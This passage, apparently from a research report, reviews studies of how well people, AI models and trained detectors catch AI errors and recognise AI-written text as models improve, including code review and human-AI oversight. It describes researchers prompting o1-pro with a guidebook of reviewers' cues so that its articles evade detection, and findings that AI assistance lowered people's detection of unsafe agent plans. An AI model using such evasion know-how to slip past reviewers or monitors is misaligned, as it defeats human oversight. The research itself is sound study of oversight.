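The closest evidence is a comparison of two university classes. In *VArsity*, Talkington and Molzahn (2025) asked students in a Georgia Tech course on electric power systems to find and correct the errors in ChatGPT's solutions. In autumn 2023, 21 of 28 students found all or nearly all the errors in a solution by GPT-4. In spring 2025, only 11 of 30 found all three errors in a solution by o1, and seven found none.

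The two models made different kinds of error. GPT-4's solution contained 11 marked errors, including a value off by a factor of a thousand. The o1 solution had mostly correct arithmetic and a sensible plan. Its main mistake was to make the circuit work perfectly at the two extremes of demand. Moving those points closer to the middle would have improved overall performance. In the worst case, o1's design left twice as much reactive power (power that flows back and forth without doing useful work) as the best design would have.

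One student solved the 2025 problem before looking at o1's solution, got the same wrong answer and then didn't know how to proceed. Solving a problem independently is normally a good way to check an answer, but it fails when the reviewer and the AI make the same mistake. Talkington and Molzahn suggest that newer models' logical errors may often resemble students' own.

The two results aren't directly comparable because the problems, students and standards of success differed. A student could miss one of GPT-4's 11 errors and still count as finding nearly all of them, but success on o1's meant finding all three. Even with a looser standard for o1, only 16 of the 30 students (53%) found at least two of its errors, compared with the 75% who found all or nearly all of GPT-4's.

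We also can't tell whether more errors got past the students in 2025 than in 2023. Together, the 2025 students caught 50 of a possible 90, so each missed 1.3 on average, but the 2023 figures don't allow the same calculation. Because o1 made far fewer errors, students could have become less likely to catch each one and still missed fewer in total.

### How a better model can lower the detection rate

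A composition effect is a change in an average caused by a change in the mix of cases, not by a change within any kind of case. In error detection, it can make reviewers look worse when a model improves.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy errors and 30% of hard ones, whichever model made them. Model A makes 40 errors in every 100 answers, most of them easy to spot. Its successor, Model B, makes 12, most of them hard.

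| Per 100 answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 30 | 3 |
| Hard errors | 10 | 9 |
| Easy errors caught | 27 | 2.7 |
| Hard errors caught | 3 | 2.7 |
| Detection rate | 75% | 45% |
| Errors missed | 10 | 6.6 |

The detection rate falls by 30 points, although reviewers catch each kind of error at the same rate as before. They also miss a third fewer errors, because Model B avoids most of the easy ones and a few of the hard ones.

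The mix of errors does seem to change between real models. In *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (2025), graders found that o1-preview made fewer mathematical errors than GPT-4o and that its errors did less damage to the rest of the solution. Some kinds of error are also consistently harder to find. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that both people and models had the most trouble with omissions. Contradictions and invented facts are visible in the text, but a reviewer can find a missing step only by knowing that it should be there. If a newer model contradicts itself less but leaves out steps as often as before, its errors will be harder to catch on average.

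To remove the composition effect, researchers can calculate a detection rate for each kind of error and average those rates using the same mix of errors for every model. With equal weight on easy and hard errors, the rate is 60% for both A and B. Researchers would need to classify the errors without looking at how many reviewers caught them, because if "hard" meant "often missed", a decline in reviewers' ability would look like an increase in hard errors.

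Reviewers could also become worse at catching hard errors, for instance if training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that people overlook. In this example, even if reviewers caught none of Model B's nine hard errors, they would still miss fewer errors per 100 answers from Model B (9.3) than from Model A (10).

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Better models also make errors less often, and people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed about 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Earlier studies of factory inspection had found a similar problem with rare defects.

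Some of this is the reasonable shift in threshold that rarer errors call for, and signal detection theory gives its size. To be right as often as possible, a reviewer should flag an answer only if it is more likely to be wrong than right. At a distance x above the midpoint between the two bell curves, the evidence is e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. If p is the share of answers that are wrong, the odds before looking are p/(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives the odds after looking, and setting the result to 1 gives the best criterion:

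c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The table applies this to a fairly skilled reviewer with a d′ of 2. The first two error rates are those of Models A and B, but here all errors are equally hard to spot.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Best criterion | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.20 | 79% | 11% | 8.5 |
| 12% | 1.00 | 50% | 2% | 6.0 |
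| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | under 0.1% | 0.9 |

The detection rate falls from 79% to 10% without any loss in the reviewer's ability. The number of missed errors also falls, because there are fewer errors. But this reviewer treats a missed error as no worse than a false alarm. If a missed error could kill someone, the reviewer should flag far more answers and accept many more false alarms.

Reviewers may also check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them, as Naito (2026) argues in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on how institutions can cope with large volumes of AI output. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people an AI diagramming tool that erred 10, 30 or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used it less. The experiment did not measure error detection, but it suggests that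 people will rely more on a model as its mistakes become less common.

This effect doesn't show up in most error-detection experiments because they include so many errors. Half of GPT-5's answers were wrong in the last Magentic-UI study, and a quarter of the model's original answers were wrong in the first Modulo experiment. The Georgia Tech students knew there were errors to find. People reviewing a system that gets one answer in a hundred wrong would probably catch a smaller share of its errors. Using the same proportion of wrong answers for every model makes generations easier to compare, but it doesn't show how detection changes when better models make fewer errors.

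### The rate caught, the number missed and the harm done

Naito calculates the number of undetected errors as V × p × (1 − d), where V is the number of outputs, p the chance that an output contains an error, and d the detection rate. The detection rate is therefore only one of three factors that determine how many errors get through. Reviewers missed 10 errors with Model A, so they miss fewer with Model B as long as they catch more than 2 of its 12 errors, a detection rate of about 17%.

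Heavier use can reverse this. If people use Model B for twice as many answers because it is better, and detection stays at 45%, reviewers miss 13.2 errors, compared with 10 before. They would also have twice as much to read, which might lower the detection rate further.

A weaker model can therefore be riskier even if people are no worse at judging it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) estimates the chance that a person will rely on a confidently worded wrong answer by multiplying how often people rely on confident wording by how often the model is confident and wrong. The result was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. People relied on confident wording about 65% of the time on average, so most of the gap probably reflects how often each model was wrong.

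An organisation's own records contain only the errors that reviewers caught. Reviewers report 30 errors per 100 answers with Model A and 5.4 with Model B. The number of missed errors falls by 34% between the two models, but a manager relying on these records might think the risk has fallen by more than 80%. The organisation could estimate the number of missed errors by having experts recheck a random sample of approved answers.

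For oversight, the harm from missed errors matters most, and the number missed is a good measure of it only if errors are about equally serious. Suppose an easy error does 1 unit of harm and a hard error does 10. Reviewers miss 3 easy and 7 hard errors from Model A, for a total of 73 units. From Model B they miss 0.3 easy and 6.3 hard errors, for a total of 63.3. The number missed falls by 34%, but harm falls by only 13%. If people then trust Model B with work in which every error does a quarter more harm, the total rises to about 79, which is more than Model A's.

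The detection rate matters most for errors that are very rare but disastrous. If a model makes such an error once in 10,000 answers, even reviewers who never catch it will miss an average of only 0.01 per 100 answers. Their chance of preventing the disaster depends on how often they catch that particular kind of error, which their average detection rate for ordinary mistakes may not predict well.

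## Readers who know AI writing well

Most origin-detection studies recruit people with no special experience of AI text, and against recent models they often do little better than chance. A few people do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five skilled reviewers judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong about only one. This result is the strongest counterexample to a general decline in detection, because the reviewers faced increasingly capable models and deliberate attempts to fool them.

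### Five rounds of 60 articles

The human articles were nonfiction pieces of up to about 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each, a language model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the same title and subtitle. Every round had 30 new human articles and their counterparts, in random order and without titles, so that reviewers couldn't easily pair them.

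Reviewers labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted clues and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They reviewed roughly 8 to 12 articles an hour and had at least a week for each round. Nobody told them which answers were right.

GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first round, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote those in the second. For the third round, GPT-4o also paraphrased its articles sentence by sentence. The fourth round used o1-pro, a reasoning model that became available during the experiment.

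For the last round, the researchers tried to make o1-pro's articles undetectable. They paid each reviewer $45 to list the clues they looked for, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone using the guidebook. They kept revising their approach until the articles could fool Russell.

The table averages the published rates for the individual reviewers. The majority vote never flagged a human article.

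| AI articles by | Detection rate, majority vote | Detection rate, average of all five | Detection rate, Reviewer 3 | Detection rate, average of the other four | False alarm rate, average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 93% | 87% | 94% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 94% | 100% | 93% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100% | 95% | 93% | 95% | 4% |
| o1-pro | 97% | 79% | 17% | 95% | 3% |
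| o1-pro, disguised | 100% | 74% | 0% | 93% | 7% |

The reviewers' average detection rate fell from 93% for GPT-4o's articles to 74% for the disguised ones, a decline that the majority vote doesn't show. The drop was due to Reviewer 3, who caught 26 of GPT-4o's 30 articles, 5 of o1-pro's, and none of the disguised ones.

Reviewer 3 had started to treat informal language, such as contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", as a sign of a human author. In the second and third rounds, none of this reviewer's explanations mentioned formality, but two thirds did in the fourth and 83% in the fifth. o1-pro often wrote informally, so this cue made its text look human.

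A majority vote among five reviewers can still work when one of them fails this way. If the reviewers' mistakes were otherwise independent, the majority would catch about 97% of the disguised articles even if Reviewer 3 missed them all. If a second reviewer had also missed them all, the other three would all have had to catch an article, and the majority would have caught only 73 to 84%, depending on which reviewer had failed.

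An organisation that relied on a single skilled reviewer would have less protection. Reviewer 3 got all 60 articles right in the Claude round, so a reviewer who does well on one model can still fail on another. The group did notice that the task was getting harder. Average confidence fell from about 4.4 in the earlier rounds to 4.2 with o1-pro, and in the last round reviewers gave 15% of their judgements the lowest confidence rating.

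### What they noticed

The skilled reviewers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew which words models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised stock patterns such as "not only... but also". They expected AI grammar to be nearly perfect and human writing to contain small mistakes. They also noticed when every quoted expert spoke in the same style as the article.

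The reviewers relied on different clues, which helps explain why the vote worked so well. Only Reviewer 1 noticed the names that models gave to invented people, although 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's included an Emily or a Sarah. Reviewer 4 focused on how an article flowed, and Reviewer 5 on whether the quotations sounded natural.

Some of these clues become less reliable with newer models. Invented names were less useful for spotting o1-pro, which tended to name real people. The reviewers also took dashes and varied punctuation as signs of a human writer, but denser punctuation was later one of the best signs of GPT-5's answers. Even a good clue can mislead. When reviewers mistook a human article for AI, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "delve".

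Four people who didn't use language models, or used them only for tasks other than writing, also judged the GPT-4o articles. They flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1, compared with 3.3 for the skilled five. These four still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average.

These four tended to treat any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the skilled reviewers knew which words to look for. The four also believed that people write more grammatically than AI does, and they attributed any neutral tone to AI.

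### How the five were chosen

Russell and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human performance, so they selected reviewers for their skill. They started with five people of varied backgrounds. One, who edited AI-generated text daily, did almost perfectly, and the other four became the unskilled comparison group.

The researchers then recruited ten more people who had experience editing AI text, used language models often and had worked as writers or editors. Each took a test of five difficult articles, and the five who got at least four right went on to the full first round. Four of those five scored at least 90% in that round and joined the original high scorer.

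Luck can't explain these results. Someone guessing would have about a 19% chance of passing the five-article test but almost no chance of getting 54 out of 60 right. However, the first round was part of the selection, so its scores probably overstate the group's ability a little. The later rounds are better evidence.

This selection doesn't fully support the paper's title. Six of the ten recruits failed the tests, even though all ten used language models frequently and had a professional background in writing or editing. With so few people, the pass rate among similar recruits could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The experiment shows that some people can recognise AI articles very reliably, but not how many can, or whether they gained the skill by using AI.

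The 300 articles make the estimates for these five people fairly precise, but they don't make the group more representative. The researchers also studied only short, professionally edited articles in American English, and all the models they used are now obsolete. The results don't show that the same reviewers could recognise text from GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

People who know a subject well don't necessarily know how AI writes about it. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a study in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-generated academic texts and 64% of human ones. In other studies it covers, coaches often couldn't tell AI training plans from a human expert's, and instructors identified machine-generated student questions at close to chance.

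### Learning from feedback

Russell and colleagues suggest that feedback would have improved their reviewers' performance. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of feedback on 255 native Czech speakers who hadn't been selected for skill. They read pairs of passages of about 100 words each and were asked which one a human had written. Both passages continued the same original text, one by its author and the other by GPT-4o. The 672 pairs covered many kinds of writing.

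Each person judged 17 randomly chosen pairs and three more that served as attention checks. A randomly selected group saw the right answer after every pair, while everyone else saw their results only at the end.

| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 65.1% (62.2–67.7%) | 55.5% (52.0–58.4%) |
| d′, single-item scale | about 0.5 | about 0.2 |
| Change during the experiment | improved | no significant change |
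| Average confidence, out of 7 | 4.2 | 4.3 |

The fitted trend for the feedback group rises from roughly 53% at the start to 75% at the end. Individual points are noisy, but people seem to have learned something useful from 20 pairs. The gain was larger than in the experiment with GPT-3 text, where brief training raised accuracy to 55% at best.

Without feedback, people were less accurate the more confident they felt, and at the highest confidence level they were right less than half the time. Feedback removed this pattern. People who received it did better when they were confident, although Milička and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between confidence and accuracy across the group.

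People tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, which caused many of their errors because they found the AI passage easier to read about 70% of the time. Those who received feedback partly unlearned this assumption. A few people without feedback were consistently wrong, probably because they stuck to a faulty strategy, but nobody who received feedback was. Reviewer 3 might also have stopped relying on the informality cue after seeing a few correct answers.

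The experiment doesn't show how long the skill lasts or whether it carries over to another model. GPT-4o wrote all the AI passages at a temperature of zero, a setting that leaves very little randomness. In the paper's example, a mushroom expert begins one sentence after another with "I love". Learning to spot such repetition may not help with a model that varies its sentences.

In the Czech study, participants who used AI often did no better than the others. That study and Russell and colleagues' measured different kinds of experience, so their results don't necessarily conflict. One of Russell and colleagues' unskilled reviewers used chatbots every day, but not for writing. Editing AI text probably teaches people more about its style than asking a chatbot for facts does. The Czech estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect of frequent use, which would fit the advantage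 that regular chatbot users had in finding GPT-5's answers.

### A pool with more practised readers

If experience helps, the population from which a study draws its reviewers will change even when researchers recruit in the same way. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, based on polling by Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos. The March survey had 2,021 respondents from a panel recruited by randomly sampling addresses (Epoch AI, *Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

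Use is also widespread in other surveys, but the level depends heavily on the question. Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports 24% daily use in February, three times Epoch AI's March figure for near-daily use. Edison Research's *Weekly AI Usage Up 36 Million Americans in Three Months* (2026) reports that weekly use rose from 52% to 65% between February and May. Changes are therefore safer to compare within one survey series, though even that can be difficult. In October, Epoch AI changed the top answer on its scale to "5 or more days", so the six-day series can't be extended directly.

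To see how this could affect a detection trend, suppose researchers test an older model in March and a newer one in August, each time on a representative sample of adults. The shares of near-daily users in this table come from Edelman, but the accuracies are assumed for illustration.

| | March, older model | August, newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Share who use AI nearly every day | 8% | 19% |
| Their accuracy (assumed) | 90% | 87% |
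| Everyone else's accuracy (assumed) | 55% | 52% |
| Average accuracy of the sample | 57.8% | 58.7% |

Both groups do 3 points worse against the newer model, but the overall average rises by almost a point because the mix of people has changed. Near-daily users are 35 points more accurate than everyone else in this example, and their share of the sample grows by 11 points. This adds 35 × 0.11, or about 3.9 points, to the average, which more than offsets the 3-point decline. Error detection has a similar composition effect, but there the mix of errors changes.

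The assumed 90% is probably too high, because most near-daily users probably aren't as skilled as the five in Russell and colleagues' study. If the gap between the groups were 10 points, the change in the mix would add only about 1 point. An effect of this size couldn't hide a fall as large as the 17 points seen for AI images since early Midjourney. Over several years, the effect could be larger. If near-daily use rose from 8% to 50% and the gap stayed at 35 points, the change would add almost 15 points.

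Researchers can correct for some of this by asking reviewers how they use AI and giving each group the same weight for every model. With March's mix, August's average would be 54.8%, which shows the 3-point decline. The correction fails if the makeup of the groups changes. Many of August's near-daily users had only recently started using AI so often, and they may recognise AI text less well than those who already did in March. Asking whether people edit AI writing would also help, since how often they use a chatbot may be a poor measure of what they have learned from it.

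### Human writing is changing too

The human writing in these comparisons also changes over time. To measure how much ordinary changes in writing affect automatic detectors, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained a detector on scientific abstracts from 2010 and AI rewrites of them. They then tested it on abstracts from later years up to 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. The share of human sentences it wrongly flagged as AI rose from 14% for 2010 to 27% for 2020.

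Another method, which estimates the share of AI text in a collection, attributed 2.3% of sentences from 2010 and 15.1% from 2020 to AI. The true figure was close to zero in both years, and the estimate rose because scientists had begun to write differently. The experiment tested only software, but a reader with a fixed idea of how people write could make the same mistake.

This makes it harder to interpret the rise in suspected AI use since then. In *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran detectors on peer reviews submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference, between 2019 and 2024, and the share flagged as AI text rose in the later years. Much of this rise is probably real, since an earlier study estimated that 6.5 to 16.9% of reviews at recent AI conferences might have involved substantial use of language models. But some of it could come from changes in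 how people write. When Ren and colleagues applied detectors trained on 2020 abstracts to papers from 2023 and 2025, the estimated growth in AI use was more than three times as large as with a method that adapts to newer writing.

Many texts are now written by a person and edited by AI, so it isn't clear whether researchers should label them human or AI. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared these texts with fully human and fully AI-generated ones. One of its classifiers separated human text from AI-generated text with 93% accuracy, but from AI-edited text with only 70%. Detectors that were better at recognising editing reached 88% and 93%. If the "human" texts in a new study include more AI editing than those in an old one, reviewers will probably find them harder to tell from AI text, even if the model hasn't changed.

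Some supposedly human answers may come entirely from a chatbot, since paid online participants can save time by using one. Strachan and colleagues excluded 13 people in 2023, but that count doesn't show how common this is because it also includes people who hadn't answered the questions. A reliable figure is hard to get because researchers would have to recognise the AI text themselves.

Even modest contamination would lower measured accuracy. Suppose a chatbot secretly wrote one in five of the "human" texts in a study with equal numbers of human and AI texts. A perfect reviewer would flag all of them, the researchers would count these as false alarms, and the reviewer's measured accuracy would be 90%. The same contamination would lower the accuracy of Russell and colleagues' five reviewers on GPT-4o's articles from 95% to about 86%, with no loss of ability. If contamination grew from one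 study to the next, detection would therefore appear to decline.

Paid reviewers could also paste the texts into a chatbot and submit its verdict. That could raise accuracy, since GPT-5 was much better than people at identifying its own answers, but the study would no longer measure human ability.

Researchers could avoid contamination by using only human texts from before ChatGPT, but Ren and colleagues warn that these are increasingly out of date. Verified new writing is expensive, because someone has to pay the writers and make sure they don't use AI. Ren and colleagues add that paid writing differs from other human writing.

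What researchers tell writers can affect whether judges think their text is human-written. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers saw a warning about AI detection and others didn't. Judges then compared a document from each group and had to pick the human-written one. They chose the warned writer's document in 54% of 1,999 comparisons, a small but statistically significant preference.

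## AI reviewers over the same generations

As AI models improve, their output becomes harder for people to judge, but the models also get better at reviewing AI output. If AI reviewers improve faster than unaided human detection declines, oversight might not suffer.

### 72 models, one set of documents

*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 models released between July 2024 and November 2026. Each model read one document at a time, without tools or web access, and judged whether a person or an AI had thought of the ideas and which had written the prose. The documents came from 24 public datasets of news, essays, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. Ten models judged the full collection, and their scores cover 36,427 documents. The trend across all 72 models comes from a sample of 860 documents.

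| Model | Prose right | Ideas right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 55% | 54% | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 94% | 97% | 91% |

Guessing would get about 50% on each question and 25% on both, so GPT-4o did barely better than chance. Accuracy rose with general ability, with a correlation of 0.94 between accuracy and Epoch Capabilities Index score among the 61 models that had one. The index combines many benchmarks.

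The best AI reviewers also raise very few false alarms. On the full collection, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and flagged only one of 9,687 English texts written by humans. The models did worse when an AI had reworded a person's ideas. Even Fable 5.2 recognised these texts as AI-written only 81% of the time, although some of them had very light edits.

Many of the datasets were public before the newest models finished training, so the models might have memorized some documents. Memorization probably explains little of the result, because accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most 3.4% lower than on the fiction in the full collection.

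This rise can't be compared directly with the human decline, because Desai and colleagues tested different reviewers on the same documents, while the human studies mostly tested the same kind of reviewer on documents from different writers. A fair comparison has to vary both the reviewer and the writer.

### Each generation as writer and reviewer

In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) had 15 models write 1,000 texts each, then had every model judge all 15,000 texts along with 1,000 human ones. Two of the models date from 2023 and early 2024, five from 2024–25, and eight from 2026. The d′ values in the table are approximate because they are calculated from the average rates.

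| Reviewers | Detection rate, text by early models | Text by 2024–25 models | Text by 2026 models | False alarm rate | d′ on their own generation's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early models | 16% | 17% | 18% | 13% | 0.1 |
| 2024–25 models | 60% | 60% | 52% | 37% | 0.6 |
| 2026 models | 93% | 94% | 87% | 4% | 2.9 |

The early models labeled almost every text human. The 2024–25 models caught far more AI text but also flagged over a third of the human texts as AI, so their detection rate alone overstates their improvement. The 2026 models were much better at both catching AI text and recognizing human text.

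An AI reviewer that stays the same catches a smaller share of AI text as the models writing it improve, much as people do. The 2026 models missed 13.4% of text by their own generation, about twice the share they missed from older models. But replacing the reviewer with a newer model more than offset this decline. When each generation judged its own text, average accuracy rose from 52% to 62% and then 92%.

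These results fit the earlier finding that GPT-5 recognised its own answers far better than GPT-4 did. They also suggest that GPT-5's familiarity with its own style wasn't the main reason. Four of the 15 models were significantly better at recognising their own text than other text from the same generation, and three were significantly worse.

Accuracy still depends heavily on the choice of model, with averages among the 2026 models ranging from about 84% to 99%. The starting point of the trend is uncertain because it is based on only two early models.

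### Trained detectors can fail with one release

Journals and conferences often use specialised detectors, which learn from labelled examples of human and AI text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the rewrites and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

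Detectors caught a median of 99.9% of rewrites by a version they had trained on. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions still caught over 85% of rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions. The exceptions were GPT-5, at 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, the first open-weight model in Meta's Muse family, at 3.8%. These two also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors. The detectors had learned cues that stopped working on a new model, as had the skilled reader who took informal language as a sign of human writing until o1-pro started using it.

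Detectors trained only on the latest OpenAI models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Together, the 23 specialised detectors caught nearly all the AI text but flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because each added some false alarms of its own. A single detector trained on all 23 versions kept false alarms near 1% but missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

A commercial detector, Pangram 3.3.2, was just as uneven. It labelled 6.5% of GPT-5's rewrites as fully human, compared with 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's. Its miss rate was not significantly related to release date. A smooth trend line would therefore describe these detectors poorly, because they can work well for several releases and then fail on the next.

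### Which bugs do AI code reviewers catch?

The clearest series on error detection comes from software. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 known bugs from 98 open-source projects. Each AI reviewed the original pull requests without being told that they contained bugs. A bug counted as caught if it matched one of the AI's five top-ranked findings.

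Human reviewers caught half of these bugs before the code was merged and missed the other half, which developers found later. Yang and colleagues built the test this way, so human review scores exactly 50%. That score doesn't measure the share of bugs human reviewers catch in practice. The collection process yielded similar numbers of each kind, but Yang and colleagues sampled and filtered the two kinds separately, and neither group includes bugs that nobody ever found.

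| Reviewer | Bugs people caught before merging | Bugs people missed until later | All bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% by definition | 0% by definition | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% |
| People and Opus 4.6 (calculated) | 100% | 36.4% | 68.2% |
| People and Opus 5 | 100% | 64.2% | 82.1% |

The second column of results is more informative than the total. The AI could catch 36% of the bugs that human reviewers missed, and five months later it could catch 64%. Human review adds about 20 points to Opus 4.6's score but only 10 to Opus 5's. People were still better at noticing hard-to-maintain code, while the AI reviewers did better on severe bugs.

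Part of the improvement may come from a lower threshold for flagging problems. Opus 5 listed about six findings per review and Opus 4.6 about two. If only the top finding counts, the detection rate rose from 36% to 42%, a much smaller gain. The benchmark doesn't count false alarms, so we can't calculate d′. Many AI comments may be of little use. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers'.

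Tests on open-source bugs may also overstate how well AI reviewers perform. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from a large company's private code. About a fifth of that gap arose because fewer of the private-code bugs were visible in the changed lines. The models may also have seen some of the open-source projects, including later fixes, during training.

AI reviewers did far worse on instruction files, which tell coding agents how to work on a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), three AI reviewers each raised 1.3% to 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised. People more often objected that something was missing, while AI reviewers commented more on formatting. The test counts only concerns that people noticed, so it favours people even more than the bug benchmark does. Even so, such low figures suggest AI reviewers can't yet replace people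 where there is no clear standard of correctness.

### Twice the output and no more reverts

A company doesn't know how many bugs its reviewers miss, so it may look instead at how often developers revert, or undo, a change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had set out to double its developers' output with AI.

| | Before | April 2026 |
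|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reviewers may still have missed more errors than before, because a revert happens only if someone notices a problem and undoes the change instead of repairing it. He and colleagues point out that the measure doesn't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

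When output grows, a falling revert rate can also hide a rise in the number of reverts. He et al. estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Bug fixes rose 2.6-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these addressed old defects or new ones in AI-written code.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 changes, 50 of which contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors and miss 20. Developers later revert five of the 20 faulty changes, or 0.5% of all changes. Now suppose developers submit 2,000 changes, 100 of which contain a serious error, and reviewers catch only 40% of the errors and miss 60. Developers later revert ten of the 60, a smaller share than before, perhaps because fewer people have read the code. The reverted changes are still 0.5% of the total.

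### Reviewing with an AI's help

Early evidence on combining people and AI was encouraging. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from a benchmark of school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to work through.

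| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the chatbot | 75% | 77% |

People working with the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than it did alone, so they must have correctly answered at least three in ten of the questions it would have got wrong. This figure is rough because the people and the chatbot didn't answer exactly the same questions. Participants caught errors by asking about each option separately, restarting the conversation and requesting quotations they could check.

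The results come from only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person from each group who had done far better than the others when working without help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question. People overseeing a model on questions that nobody else can answer would not get that feedback.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive. At least three people answered each question in each condition, and the study used their most common answer. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, with reasons. In another, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and answered the parts it was confident about.

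| Human accuracy | Sonnet: without help → with help | Gemini: without help → with help |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong alone | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right alone | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly changed with a model's help, but people were much less likely to be right when the model was wrong. They detected 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With help, they were also more accurate on safe plans, so the lower detection rates could partly reflect greater trust rather than a loss of ability. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the help caused these changes.

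The unaided people were right in some cases where Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to trust would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But it is hard to know which to trust. Across 260 set-ups for choosing automatically between human and AI answers, the best rule for each scored an average of 0.3 points below the better source alone.

Bowman and colleagues may have got better results because their participants had to question the chatbot and could learn from feedback, while those using Gemini mostly checked answers it had already filled in. Neither study compared successive generations of the assisting model, so neither shows whether people with help are getting better or worse at catching errors.

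### Which curve describes oversight?

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of developers surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39% and 46% used AI to generate review comments with a person involved, and 13% to 23% let AI generate them on its own.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for replacing human reviewers with AI agents, which can keep a project's full history and tests in view, fix what they find, and work at any hour. Yang and colleagues would let AI review code without a human only when the changes are narrow and have minor consequences. The AI's detection rate already matters most where AI is the only reviewer, which may include many of the 32% of pull requests at He and colleagues' company that had no human review.

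Where a person still approves the work, the most relevant measure is how many of the AI reviewer's missed errors that person catches. If the AI catches a share a of all errors, and the person catches a share h of those the AI missed, then

share of errors missed by both = (1 − a) × (1 − h)

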